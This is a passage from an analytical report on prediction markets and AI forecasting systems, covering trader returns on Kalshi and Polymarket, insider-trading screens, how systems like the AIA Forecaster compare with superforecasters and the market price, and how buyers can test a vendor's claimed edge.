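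The best account-level evidence from Kalshi covers only one month. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymous data that Kalshi supplied on its election markets before the 2024 US election.

| Trades placed | Share of users | Share of volume | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
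| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The busiest 0.2% of users did nearly four-fifths of the trading and were the only group to make money. Crane and Strumpf argue that these traders set the price and bet for profit rather than for the candidate they preferred. The side taken by people with more than 100 trades was unrelated to how their home areas voted.

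The returns in the table are less informative because so many of the bets depended on the same result. People who traded once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, whose contracts cost about 40 cents for most of the month. If she had won, they would probably have made a large profit, and amateurs might have looked skilled in the table. The top group's 1.5% return is for the group as a whole, so most of its members could have lost money. Pew found that the typical Polymarket account with at least 1,000 trades in six weeks lost about $140.

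The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that takers on Kalshi, the traders who accept existing offers, lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026, about 64% of it on sports. Total losses were about 1.8% of the trading volume in its data. The institute, which wants tighter regulation, treats all takers as ordinary users, but professionals accept offers too, so ordinary users could have lost more or less than this.

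When news breaks, a well-informed trader can accept a maker's old offer before the maker can cancel it. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that makers still earned twice as much per contract in the type of market where informed trading moved prices more. Traders there bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly ended in "no", and makers gained more from those bets than they lost to better-informed traders. Makers' profits may therefore depend on a steady supply of customers who overpay, and could shrink if those customers left or started using AI forecasters themselves.

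### How much of the profit comes from inside information

Some winners had information that no outsider could have found through research. US prosecutors have charged a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using secret information to make over $400,000 betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They have also charged a Google employee, Michele Spagnuolo, with using company data to make over $1.2 million betting on the year's most popular searches.

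Nobody knows how common this is. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir searched Polymarket trades from February 2024 to February 2026 for bets that were unusually large, one-sided, profitable and close to the deadline. Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* reports that they found more than 210,000 suspicious bets, which won nearly 70% of the time and made $143 million. The win rate isn't independent evidence of cheating, because profitability was one of the search criteria. Mitts calls the method a statistical screen that can't show how any particular trader got the information.

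The Roosevelt Institute cites a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that 0.1% of Polymarket users made almost $500 million, or 67% of all profits, from November 2022 onward. That implies total profits of roughly $750 million, so even if every suspicious bet came from an insider, inside information would account for only about a fifth of the total. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the screen will miss insiders who make small bets. Gómez-Cram and his co-authors flagged far fewer candidates, 1,950 accounts or about 0.1% of those they studied. Akey and colleagues looked closely at the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners' results.

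The evidence of insider trading is stronger for some subjects than for the market as a whole. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that longshot bets on military action won 52% of the time. Bets at long odds should usually lose, and it's hard to believe that outsiders reading the news could do so well. The group's follow-up, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), classified 12,355 accounts that had made longshot bets and identified 152 suspicious accounts in military markets. Other traders can see these bets on the blockchain and copy them, so some accounts that seem to forecast well may only be following insiders.

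Legal and statistical categories don't always match the difference between public and secret information. Mitts would class a sophisticated private model of the 2024 election as non-public information, because the rest of the world didn't have it. But if its builder used only polls and past results, other people could have done the same work. An AI forecaster that made large, late and successful bets based on news reports could look as suspicious as a soldier betting on secret information. A regulator would need to see the system's sources and the time of each forecast to tell the two apart.

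Insiders are also a risk to an honest AI forecaster. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date. Suppose the chance of a military strike by Friday is 10% based on public evidence, and the forecaster offers to sell "yes" contracts at 12 cents. Its forecast may be as good as public information allows, but the most eager buyer could be someone who has already seen the orders.

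## How AI forecasters work and how they compare with the best people

Without inside information, an AI forecaster has to find the right public material and turn it into a good probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest accounts of how a system does this. It describes a system they built at the hedge fund Bridgewater and reports how much the main parts add to the system's accuracy.

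### From a question to a probability

The AIA Forecaster answers a yes/no question in four steps:

1. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately. Each chooses its own searches and uses what it finds to decide what to look for next.
2. Each copy writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
3. A supervisor, which is another run of a language model, reads the ten explanations and looks for disagreements, such as different figures for how often similar events have happened. It runs more searches to settle them and gives a new probability. If it reports high confidence in the change, its figure replaces the average of the ten. Otherwise the average stands.
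4. A fixed formula moves the result away from 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the method used by the startup Cassi AI, which adds a first step of splitting the question into sub-questions. For a question about whether a country will hold an election by June, these might include whether the law fixes a date and whether officials have started registering candidates. The system searches for recent material, filters out what is old or irrelevant, and gives the rest to several different models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

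### What each step adds

Alur and colleagues tested versions of their system on 498 questions from the July 2024 round of ForecastBench that superforecasters had also answered.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search, one run | 0.1182 |
| Search, average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Search, ten runs and a supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Finished system, with the correction | 0.1076 |
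| Superforecasters (median answer) | 0.1110 |

Search helps most when the model chooses each query based on the last result. With the same search provider, this method scored 0.1140 (lower is better), compared with 0.1174 for three queries written in advance. A weaker provider with queries written in advance scored 0.1217, hardly better than no search.

The table probably understates the value of search, because a model's own knowledge was still fairly recent for those questions. OpenAI's o3, which Alur and colleagues used for comparison, has knowledge up to May 2024, only two months before the round. In August 2025, they ran the AIA Forecaster on live prediction markets. On the 64 markets that soon closed, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

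Averaging the forecasts from several runs reduces noise, as averaging several people's forecasts does. On a separate set of 1,610 questions, accuracy improved sharply from one run to five, but only slightly from five to 15.

The supervisor is useful only if it can search. When a model combined the ten forecasts without searching, it gave too much weight to outliers and scored 0.1168, worse than a plain average of the ten. A model asked to pick the best of the ten did worse still, at 0.1191.

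It's less clear how much the supervisor adds to the finished system. Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.1076, for the whole system and for the plain average of ten runs after correction. The supervisor's small advantage may therefore disappear after the correction formula is applied.

The formula corrects for language models' tendency to hedge. Alur and colleagues found that a model might forecast 60% when the evidence supported 85%, and they suspect that training on human feedback causes this. Their formula, a form of Platt scaling, turns the probability into odds and raises the odds to the power of √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become about 2 to 1, or 67%. A forecast of 80% becomes 92%, and 50% stays the same.

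Suppose the true chance is 70% and the model forecasts 60%. The correction cuts the avoidable part of its expected Brier score from 0.0100 to 0.0010. But if the true chance is 60%, the same forecast is already right, and the correction adds 0.0047 to the expected score. The correction also makes the forecast worse whenever the forecast and the true chance are on opposite sides of 50%.

Without the correction, the system would have scored slightly worse than the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues also applied the correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, and their system stayed ahead even with the exponent that gave the superforecasters their best score. They describe the system and the superforecasters as statistically indistinguishable.

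A correction that suits one model may not suit the next. Metaculus, a public forecasting site that runs tournaments for AI systems, surveyed bot makers in its spring 2026 tournament. Bots that pushed their forecasts towards 0 or 100% tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.30. This could easily be chance, since Metaculus tested 33 features on about 40 bots and none was significant after allowing for the number of tests. A buyer should still ask whether the seller has checked its correction on its current model.

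Longer reasoning seems to help more reliably. In the same tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. GPT-5.1's score against the other Metaculus bots rose from 4.56 to 11.32.

### Cost and speed

In July 2026, a FutureSearch forecast took five minutes and cost $8. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for one question costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At $8 a forecast, a ministry could update 100 questions every week for $41,600 a year. Few institutions could get human superforecasters to update that many questions weekly at all.

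The speed also lets a forecaster look at more sources. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI system can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. He works with the startup Preseen, whose system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government PDFs for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. He also says that AI forecasters can't read some web pages that people can, and that they are sometimes overconfident or miss connections that a person would make.

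### Ten bots against ten professionals

The best direct comparison with people comes from Metaculus, which hires forecasters with excellent records on its site and calls them Pros. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring 2026 tournament. The bots answered 297 questions that counted, and ten Pros answered a random 99 of them.

Metaculus kept the Pros' forecasts private so that bots couldn't copy them. The Pros had three days for each question. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, so they had slightly later news. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them.

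Metaculus chose its bot team by ranking the bots on the questions the Pros didn't answer and taking the top ten. If it had ranked them on the shared questions, which were used to compare the teams, it would have picked some bots just because they had been lucky on those questions. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

If the event happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability). If it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities the teams gave to "no". Suppose the bots give the event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 70%. The bots score −15.4 if the event happens and +28.8 if it doesn't. If 70% is the true chance, the bots' expected score is −2.2.

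The table gives the average scores for every season with a Pro comparison. The last column illustrates the size of each gap with an example in which the Pros always forecast 70% and that is the correct probability. It gives the forecast below 70% that would produce the bots' average score in the table.

| Season | Bot team's score | Pros significantly ahead? | Equivalent bot forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
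| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 46% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 49% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 41% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 39% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 62% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 67% |

The bots showed no clear progress against the Pros until mid-2025, then almost caught up within a year. The series has no score for autumn 2025, so we can't tell how sudden the change was. The further gain between spring and summer 2026 could easily be due to chance.

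Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. If the two teams were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 94% of the time. A tournament of this size can't detect a modest difference, so the result doesn't prove the teams are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to +2.37. The lower end is equivalent to the bots forecasting 55% when the Pros rightly forecast 70%, which would matter to anyone choosing between them.

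The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots were ahead by an average of 3.47 points on questions that asked for a number, such as the price of petrol, but behind by 2.51 on yes/no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. These groups are small (only nine questions were multiple-choice), so the differences may not last. If they do, a ministry asking whether a ceasefire will hold should expect less from the bots than the overall spring average implies.

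### One bot is weaker than ten

People still lead when Metaculus ranks forecasters individually. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places on the shared questions. In summer, they took six of the top ten, including the top four.

The individual ranking probably overstates the Pros' individual skill a little. They could read one another's forecasts and comments, so each Pro's score partly reflects the work of the other nine. The bots worked separately, so putting them in a team gave them the benefit of one another's work, which the Pros already had.

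A buyer usually gets one system, though, rather than the ten best. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Anyone combining systems should therefore choose them by past accuracy rather than add as many as possible.

An ordinary chatbot is weaker still. Metaculus enters its own simple bots in the tournament, which search the news and run a fixed prompt five times. The prompt asks the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could be "no" or "yes". One of these bots won in early 2025, but the best of them came 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Specialised systems have become much better at using the same models.

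Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* ranks models that use a standard prompt. Claude Opus 5 leads them with about 16 points, well behind the human benchmarks at the top of the table, which score about 34 and 24. The claim that AI forecasts as well as the best people therefore applies to specialised systems, and the evidence for it is strongest for a team of them.

### The Metaculus Cup and a finance tournament

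The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems, with about 50 questions. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's system came third. By August 20, de Neufville reports, an AI system called laertes was leading the summer Cup with 661 points to the best human's 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems took the top two places when the Cup ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), and no AI system had won before.

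Astral Codex Ten reported that in July, Metaculus forecasters had given an AI only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. One surprise doesn't show that they were badly calibrated, and they did put the chance of an AI winning before 2030 at 95%.

The Cup shows that AI systems can compete at the top, but it is a poor measure of who is better on average. De Neufville says Cup results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. Finishing first among many entrants on 50 questions takes luck as well as skill, and the rankings change a lot from season to season. Only two people were in both the spring top ten and the provisional summer top ten in July. Two AI systems were also in both, but one of Preseen's had fallen to 40th. The autumn Cup, which according to Metaculus runs until January 1, 2027, will help show whether the summer winners can win again.

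AI systems may be strongest in finance. Preseen's bot won Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, beating one of the best human Cup players. Bots also lead on numerical questions, and both results fit the idea that they do best where there is plenty of data. In July, before the summer Cup ended, Astral Codex Ten's best guess was that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else. A single finance tournament was weak evidence for that guess.

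### The dispute over ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. For each system, it tested whether chance alone could explain the gap it saw between the system's accuracy and the superforecasters'.

| System | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
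| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A high p-value means that the data don't rule out equality, not that they confirm it. If Google DeepMind's entry and the human forecasters were equally skilled, chance would produce such a result about one time in seven, so the result is weak evidence of a human lead and doesn't establish a tie. Cassi's result is closer to what we would expect from equal skill.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. It generates dataset questions automatically from data such as share prices and conflict records, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on those by May. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often require more judgement. In July, Cassi's system became the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

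But its lead isn't evidence of an edge over the market. Entrants could see the market price on these questions, and Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price.

More systems may soon pass the superforecasters on dataset questions. In July, 17 entries were above them on a preliminary ranking, and the top three were from the startup Torchcast. An entry needs only 225 resolved dataset questions to join that ranking, which usually takes about ten days, while new entries wait 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard.

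The human score is the weakest part of the comparison. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the newest AI systems have been answering different questions. The institute estimates statistically how superforecasters would have scored on the new questions, and it warns that this becomes less reliable with time. Suppose a new system scores 0.100 and the estimate for the superforecasters is also 0.100. If the new questions were slightly easier than estimated, and superforecasters would have scored a better 0.095, they would be ahead, not tied. That error of 0.005 would be larger than the 0.0034 gap between the AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters.

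*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objects both to the age of the human forecasts and to how they were made. It says the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment's forecasters normally discuss questions and revise their probabilities as news arrives, and in the project's experiments, teams did better than individuals. The company also argues that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data.

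Good Judgment's main objection is sound, although the company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. ForecastBench's superforecaster figure is the median of forecasts that people made separately. Taking the median removes some of their random errors, but it can't reproduce what they would have learned from one another or from later news. The result therefore compares AI with superforecasters who weren't working in their usual way.

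The same objection applies to Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, because its comparison uses the same 2024 human forecasts. The system answered the same questions as the superforecasters, but after many of the outcomes were known, and Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. The systems in the July ranking forecast events that hadn't happened yet, but they answered different questions from the superforecasters. The two results don't independently confirm each other, because an unusually weak human performance in 2024 would make the AI systems look better in both comparisons.

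Metaculus's tournaments avoid most of these problems. Its Pros make new forecasts each season, on the same questions as the bots, and can talk to one another. They still finished only just ahead in spring and summer 2026. Good Judgment cited the Pros' earlier wins "by a large margin" to support its case, but it did so before Metaculus published the two closest results. The tournaments don't show how AI would do against Good Judgment's own teams, and because their questions are short-term, they don't show how it would do on longer-term ones either.

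Good Judgment offers little evidence about its own teams. It says language models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, but it gives no scores and admits that the sample is small. It also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had dipped below 90%. They were right, but a 90% forecast would have received a Brier penalty of only 0.01. If the Federal Reserve had not cut rates, a 100% forecast would have received a penalty of 1.

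A new round of superforecasts would help, and the institute planned one for autumn 2026. Good Judgment fears that another round with the same design will only "reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing public contest in which people and AI systems can update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have chosen. That would be a better test for a ministry, which needs to know how well people and AI systems would each do on the ministry's own questions.

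### Who sells forecasts

Customers can now buy forecasts from people or from AI companies. Good Judgment sells its superforecasters' work, usually done with some help from AI, and Metaculus offers private versions of its platform and forecasts from its Pros. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen are among the startups building specialised AI forecasting systems.

The tournaments give little reason to think any one seller is far ahead. In spring, the average scores of the ten best bots were too close for Metaculus to tell which was the most accurate. Two of Preseen's bots came second and fifth, Mantic's came fourth and Cassi's sixth. But if each maker is counted once, seven of the top ten makers were hobbyists, including two of the top three. FutureSearch's bot had one of the five best averages, but it answered only 51 of the 297 questions, so it finished 41st and its average may owe much to luck.

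## Whether AI forecasts improve on the market price

People can often get a free forecast of a major public event by looking up its price on a prediction market. A system that matches good human forecasters is useful to a ministry when no such price exists. An investor who can already see a price needs the system to improve on it, which is harder because the price combines the views of many traders, including some good forecasters. A system can get a respectable score just by repeating the price.

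Some AI systems have forecast less accurately than the market price. In ForecastBench's first test, in 2024, the best AI entry had a Brier score of about 0.11 on market questions, while the market prices scored 0.096 (lower is better). The entry's prompt included those prices, so it would have done better by copying them, as Alur and colleagues point out.

### What copying the price would score

ForecastBench shows entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, but compares their accuracy with that of the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news. It subtracts the market's Brier score from each entrant's, so a negative number means the entrant did better. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, compared the two prices on 3,175 questions and found Brier scores of 0.0767 for the newer price and 0.0843 for the older one. An entrant who copied the price in the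 prompt would therefore score about 0.0076 worse than the market.

The published scores are on a different scale, where higher is better:

Index = 100 × (1 − √(d + 0.0769))

Here d is the entrant's Brier score minus the market's, which averaged 0.0769 in August 2026. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to everything that later happened.

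| Forecast | Brier score minus the market's | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median answer) | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copy of the price in the prompt | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a forecast that copies the market price given in the prompt. ForecastBench also runs its own simple models with and without that price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would get by always forecasting 50%. Most of their apparent skill therefore came from the price, and even with it they scored slightly worse than the price alone.

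### The 527 tests

Dominus tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. It is harder to tell whether any were more accurate, because with so many tests some will appear better by chance. About 90 entries weren't clearly worse than the market. If none of them had an edge, about two would still be expected to appear better, and two did. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, no entry was significantly more accurate than the market.

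The two were Cassi's system (p = 0.004 before the correction) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that it is fair to leave these results uncorrected because others had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench recruited as its human benchmark before anyone knew their scores, but less convincing for Cassi's system. The Forecasting Research Institute singled it out because it had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, so the new test largely reuses the results that drew attention to it. But the superforecasters' lead comes from only 57 questions, all forecast on one day in July 2024.

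The test compares the 442 entries with a newer price than the one they were shown. Dominus describes them as worse than the older price, but some may have matched or even beaten it. For the same reason, the superforecasters' lead over the price they saw was probably larger than 0.0173. It's hard to tell how AI systems with web access compare with the price they were shown, since they may have looked up a newer one themselves.

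Dominus lists nine limits to the analysis. Several concern copying:

- A forecast close to the price isn't proof that a system copied it, and outside teams don't publish their prompts.
- The comparison of models with and without the price covers only ForecastBench's own models.
- The copier's score assumes a representative mix of questions, and it moves as the mix changes.

Scores on the published index also change over time. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although neither their forecasts nor their lead over the market had changed. It fell because the market's average error had risen, which lowers the index score for the same lead. Two entries are therefore best compared using scores from the same day.

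The kind of question also matters. About half of ForecastBench's market prices were within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for improvement. Entrants did best against the market when the price was near 50%. The market prices come from Polymarket, where people bet real money, and from Manifold, Metaculus and Infer, where they generally don't. This mix of prices is probably easier to beat than prices from a busy market where traders can lose money.

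### A worse forecast that still helps

Whether Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster beats the market price depends on the market. On 76 of ForecastBench's market questions, with the price in its prompt, it scored 0.0753 against the price's 0.0965 (lower is better). Alur and colleagues then built a harder test from a popular prediction market, using questions about politics, economics and technology settled in April and May 2025. They left out markets open for less than a week or with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. On this test the system scored 0.1258 and the price 0.1106.

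The test's 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, each forecast at five dates. Forecasts for the same market share an outcome, so they provide much less evidence than 1,610 separate events would. Even if the questions are treated as separate events, the market price's lead falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The more useful result came from combining the two. A blend with about a third of the weight on the AI forecast and two-thirds on the price scored 0.106, better than either alone. A less accurate forecast can help in this way if it tends to be wrong in different places from the price. Suppose there are two questions:

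| | True chance | Price | AI forecast | Blend (⅓ AI, ⅔ price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 70% | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Question B | 40% | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| Average expected Brier score | 0.2250 | 0.2300 | 0.2563 | 0.2263 |

The AI forecast is further from the truth than the price on both questions. On question A, the AI forecast is too high and the price is too low, so the errors cancel in the blend. On question B, the AI forecast makes the blend less accurate than the price, but only slightly, because it gets just a third of the weight.

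The general formula is simple. If F is the AI forecast's Brier score, M is the price's, w is the weight on the AI forecast, and D is the average squared difference between the forecast and the price, then

Blend's score = wF + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D

The last term is the benefit of disagreement. Giving the AI forecast some small weight will improve on the price whenever D is larger than F − M, the amount by which the AI is worse. If the price is well calibrated and the AI forecast is just the price plus random error, D and F − M are equal on average, and blending won't help. In the AIA test, F − M was 0.015 and the blend's score implies that D was about 0.04, so the system and the price typically differed by about 20 percentage points. Much of that disagreement was informative.

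To avoid overstating the blend's accuracy, Alur and colleagues scored each question with weights fitted on the others. Each fit still included the other four forecasts for the same market, but this probably made little difference because there was only one weight to choose. The right weight is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 47%. The gain also need not come from facts that traders had missed. If prices were too cautious, for example, blending in any bolder forecast would have improved them.

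In the live test of August 2025, the system scored 0.1002, slightly better than the market price's 0.1111 (lower is better), but the test covered only 64 markets, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

### Models without much research

The AIA Forecaster searches the news many times for each question. Models that do less research seem to improve on the market price much less. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) uses 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench to measure how much combining a model's forecast with the price improves predictions over the price alone. The gain was about 0.001 in log score, which would raise a 70% probability on the outcome that happened to 70.07%. Newer models showed no sign of adding more. For superforecasters the gain was about 0.09, enough to raise 70% to nearly 77%, though this figure comes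 from a single round.

The preprint comes from Vaticinus Research, which names no individual authors but says they develop forecasting systems. Its results are best treated as tentative until someone else replicates them, though one part is easy to confirm with algebra. When entrants answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score changes every entrant's score by the same amount, so it can't change their order. A leaderboard that reports each entrant's "edge" can therefore still put the entrant that best copies the market first. The preprint also found that systems with research tools, submitted by outside teams, added somewhat more than plain models. Vaticinus calls that result fragile, but it is consistent with the AIA Forecaster's success in a blend.

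The September 2026 study of Polymarket questions by Li and colleagues can't show whether AI forecasts improve on the market price because, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't compare models with market prices. It found that newer versions of Claude were no better at forecasting than older ones, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

### Interest-rate decisions

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The fullest available summary comes from Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper tested the system on past meetings from November 2024 onwards, with controls to stop the model from using later knowledge, and the system matched the market. Harford, a Financial Times columnist, also says that AI does no better or worse than the market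 on rate decisions.

The system may have caught up by following the market. According to its explanation for the April 2026 forecast, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it had cited two such trackers, Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which calculates probabilities from futures prices. Good Judgment argues that a system like this can't avoid following the market when it overreacts. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung sharply towards no further rate rises, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

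The test is too small to rule out a modest edge. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the newspaper can have used only about 14. Market prices also leave little room for improvement just before a meeting. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a study in which Kalshi's prices did better than professional forecasters. If a market gives 95% to the right decision every time, its Brier score is 0.0025, so even a perfect forecaster could improve on it by only 0.0025. An AI system would have more room to show an edge months ahead, when prices are less certain.

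Human forecasters may already have an edge here. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier Financial Times analysis, which found that superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. That is encouraging, especially since the newspaper did the calculation rather than Good Judgment, but two years contain only 16 scheduled meetings. The absolute improvement could also be small. If the futures had a Brier score of 0.02, for example, the superforecasters' score would be only 0.006 lower.

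### Company earnings and share prices

A share price already reflects what investors expect, so the equivalent test in the stock market is whether a model can predict which shares will rise or fall next. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, gave 13 language models the management commentary from 45,964 quarterly reports that US companies filed between 2001 and 2024. They asked the models to score each company's prospects, then compared the scores with how its shares later performed relative to the market.

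The relationship was weak. When Qwen3-32B, one of the better models, was also given data on how each company's finances ranked against others, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.076 with returns on the day the market could first react, and 0.039 with returns on the next day. The next-day figure is more relevant to a trader, because some of the first day's movement may have come before the report. A correlation of 0.039 accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in rankings. A fund that trades thousands of shares might still find that useful, if the gains exceeded its trading costs.

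The models also forecast the next quarter's earnings per share, but they didn't consistently beat individual analysts. When Wang and colleagues gave them the analysts' average and asked only for an adjustment, the share of forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41% to 60%, but the forecasts became less accurate. All 13 were fairly small open models, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

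### Who has beaten which prices

The strongest evidence that AI forecasts help is for forecasts combined with the market price on political, economic and technology questions. That evidence comes from a 2025 system built on OpenAI's o3, and a current system may help more.

Some newer models show signs of beating real-money prices on their own. The strongest evidence comes from Gu and colleagues' Kalshi and Polymarket data, where the top models beat the price by up to 0.0076. But these were the best of 18 models, so some of their lead may be luck. Cassi's lead on ForecastBench is larger, but it may also be partly luck for the same reason, and it is partly over prices from sites without real money. Nobody has shown that an AI system has an edge on Fed decisions. The evidence of an edge is somewhat better for human superforecasters, who led on ForecastBench questions without being picked for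 their scores and also did well on interest rates.

An investor should therefore compare a system's forecasts with the market price and also ask the seller how a blend of the two, with weights fixed in advance, would have scored. A ministry can use the blend without waiting for proof that the system beats the price on its own. Where a market is actively traded, the AIA result suggests starting with about two-thirds of the weight on the price.

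## How to test a claimed edge

Most results so far come from tests that researchers designed for their own purposes. A buyer needs to know how a particular system does on the buyer's own kind of question, and a vendor will naturally show its best results. The buyer can find out by running a separate test. Forecasts cost only a few dollars each, so most of the time and work goes into choosing questions, keeping records and waiting for outcomes.

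### The procedure

1. Choose one rival and keep to it. An investor would use the market price at the minute of each forecast, and a ministry would use its own analysts' latest probabilities. The choice can change the verdict. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one simple bot came 37th of 551 entrants. It was also 37th of the 51 who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions.
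2. Have someone other than the vendor choose the questions, ideally by drawing them at random from a long list of things the buyer wants to know.
3. Give a third party a dated copy of every forecast before anyone can know the outcome. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does something like this in public, with forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch next to those of experts. The forecasts have different dates, though, so some forecasters may have seen more news than others.
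4. Hide the rival's forecasts from the vendor until the test ends.
5. Set the scoring rule before the first forecast, along with a rule for questions that turn out to be ambiguous.
6. Score every question. A vendor that can skip questions may skip the ones it expects to lose. ForecastBench enters 50% for a missing forecast, as Dominus notes. Entering the rival's forecast is gentler, because the vendor then gets neither credit nor penalty.
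7. Repeat the test in a second period, with new questions and the same rules.

The fourth step is difficult when the rival is a market price, because a system that searches the web can find it. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction-market sites to get forecasts made without the price. On ForecastBench's market questions, going without the price worsened the AIA Forecaster's Brier score from 0.075 to 0.085. The 0.085 score is more relevant to a ministry that needs forecasts where no market exists, although news articles that quote the odds may still get through the block. An investor can instead give the system the price and measure only what the system adds. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring the edge over the crowd in this way.

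The scoring rule also matters. Counting how often a forecaster's favoured outcome happened discards most of the information in its probabilities, and Aldous (2019) calls it "an extremely inefficient procedure". The Brier score, where lower is better, is a much better measure, but it gives little weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% chance of "yes" and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the rest scores 0.125. Another forecaster has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers the average score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and wins with about 0.10 overall. A ministry that mainly wants warning of coups should score its rare events separately.

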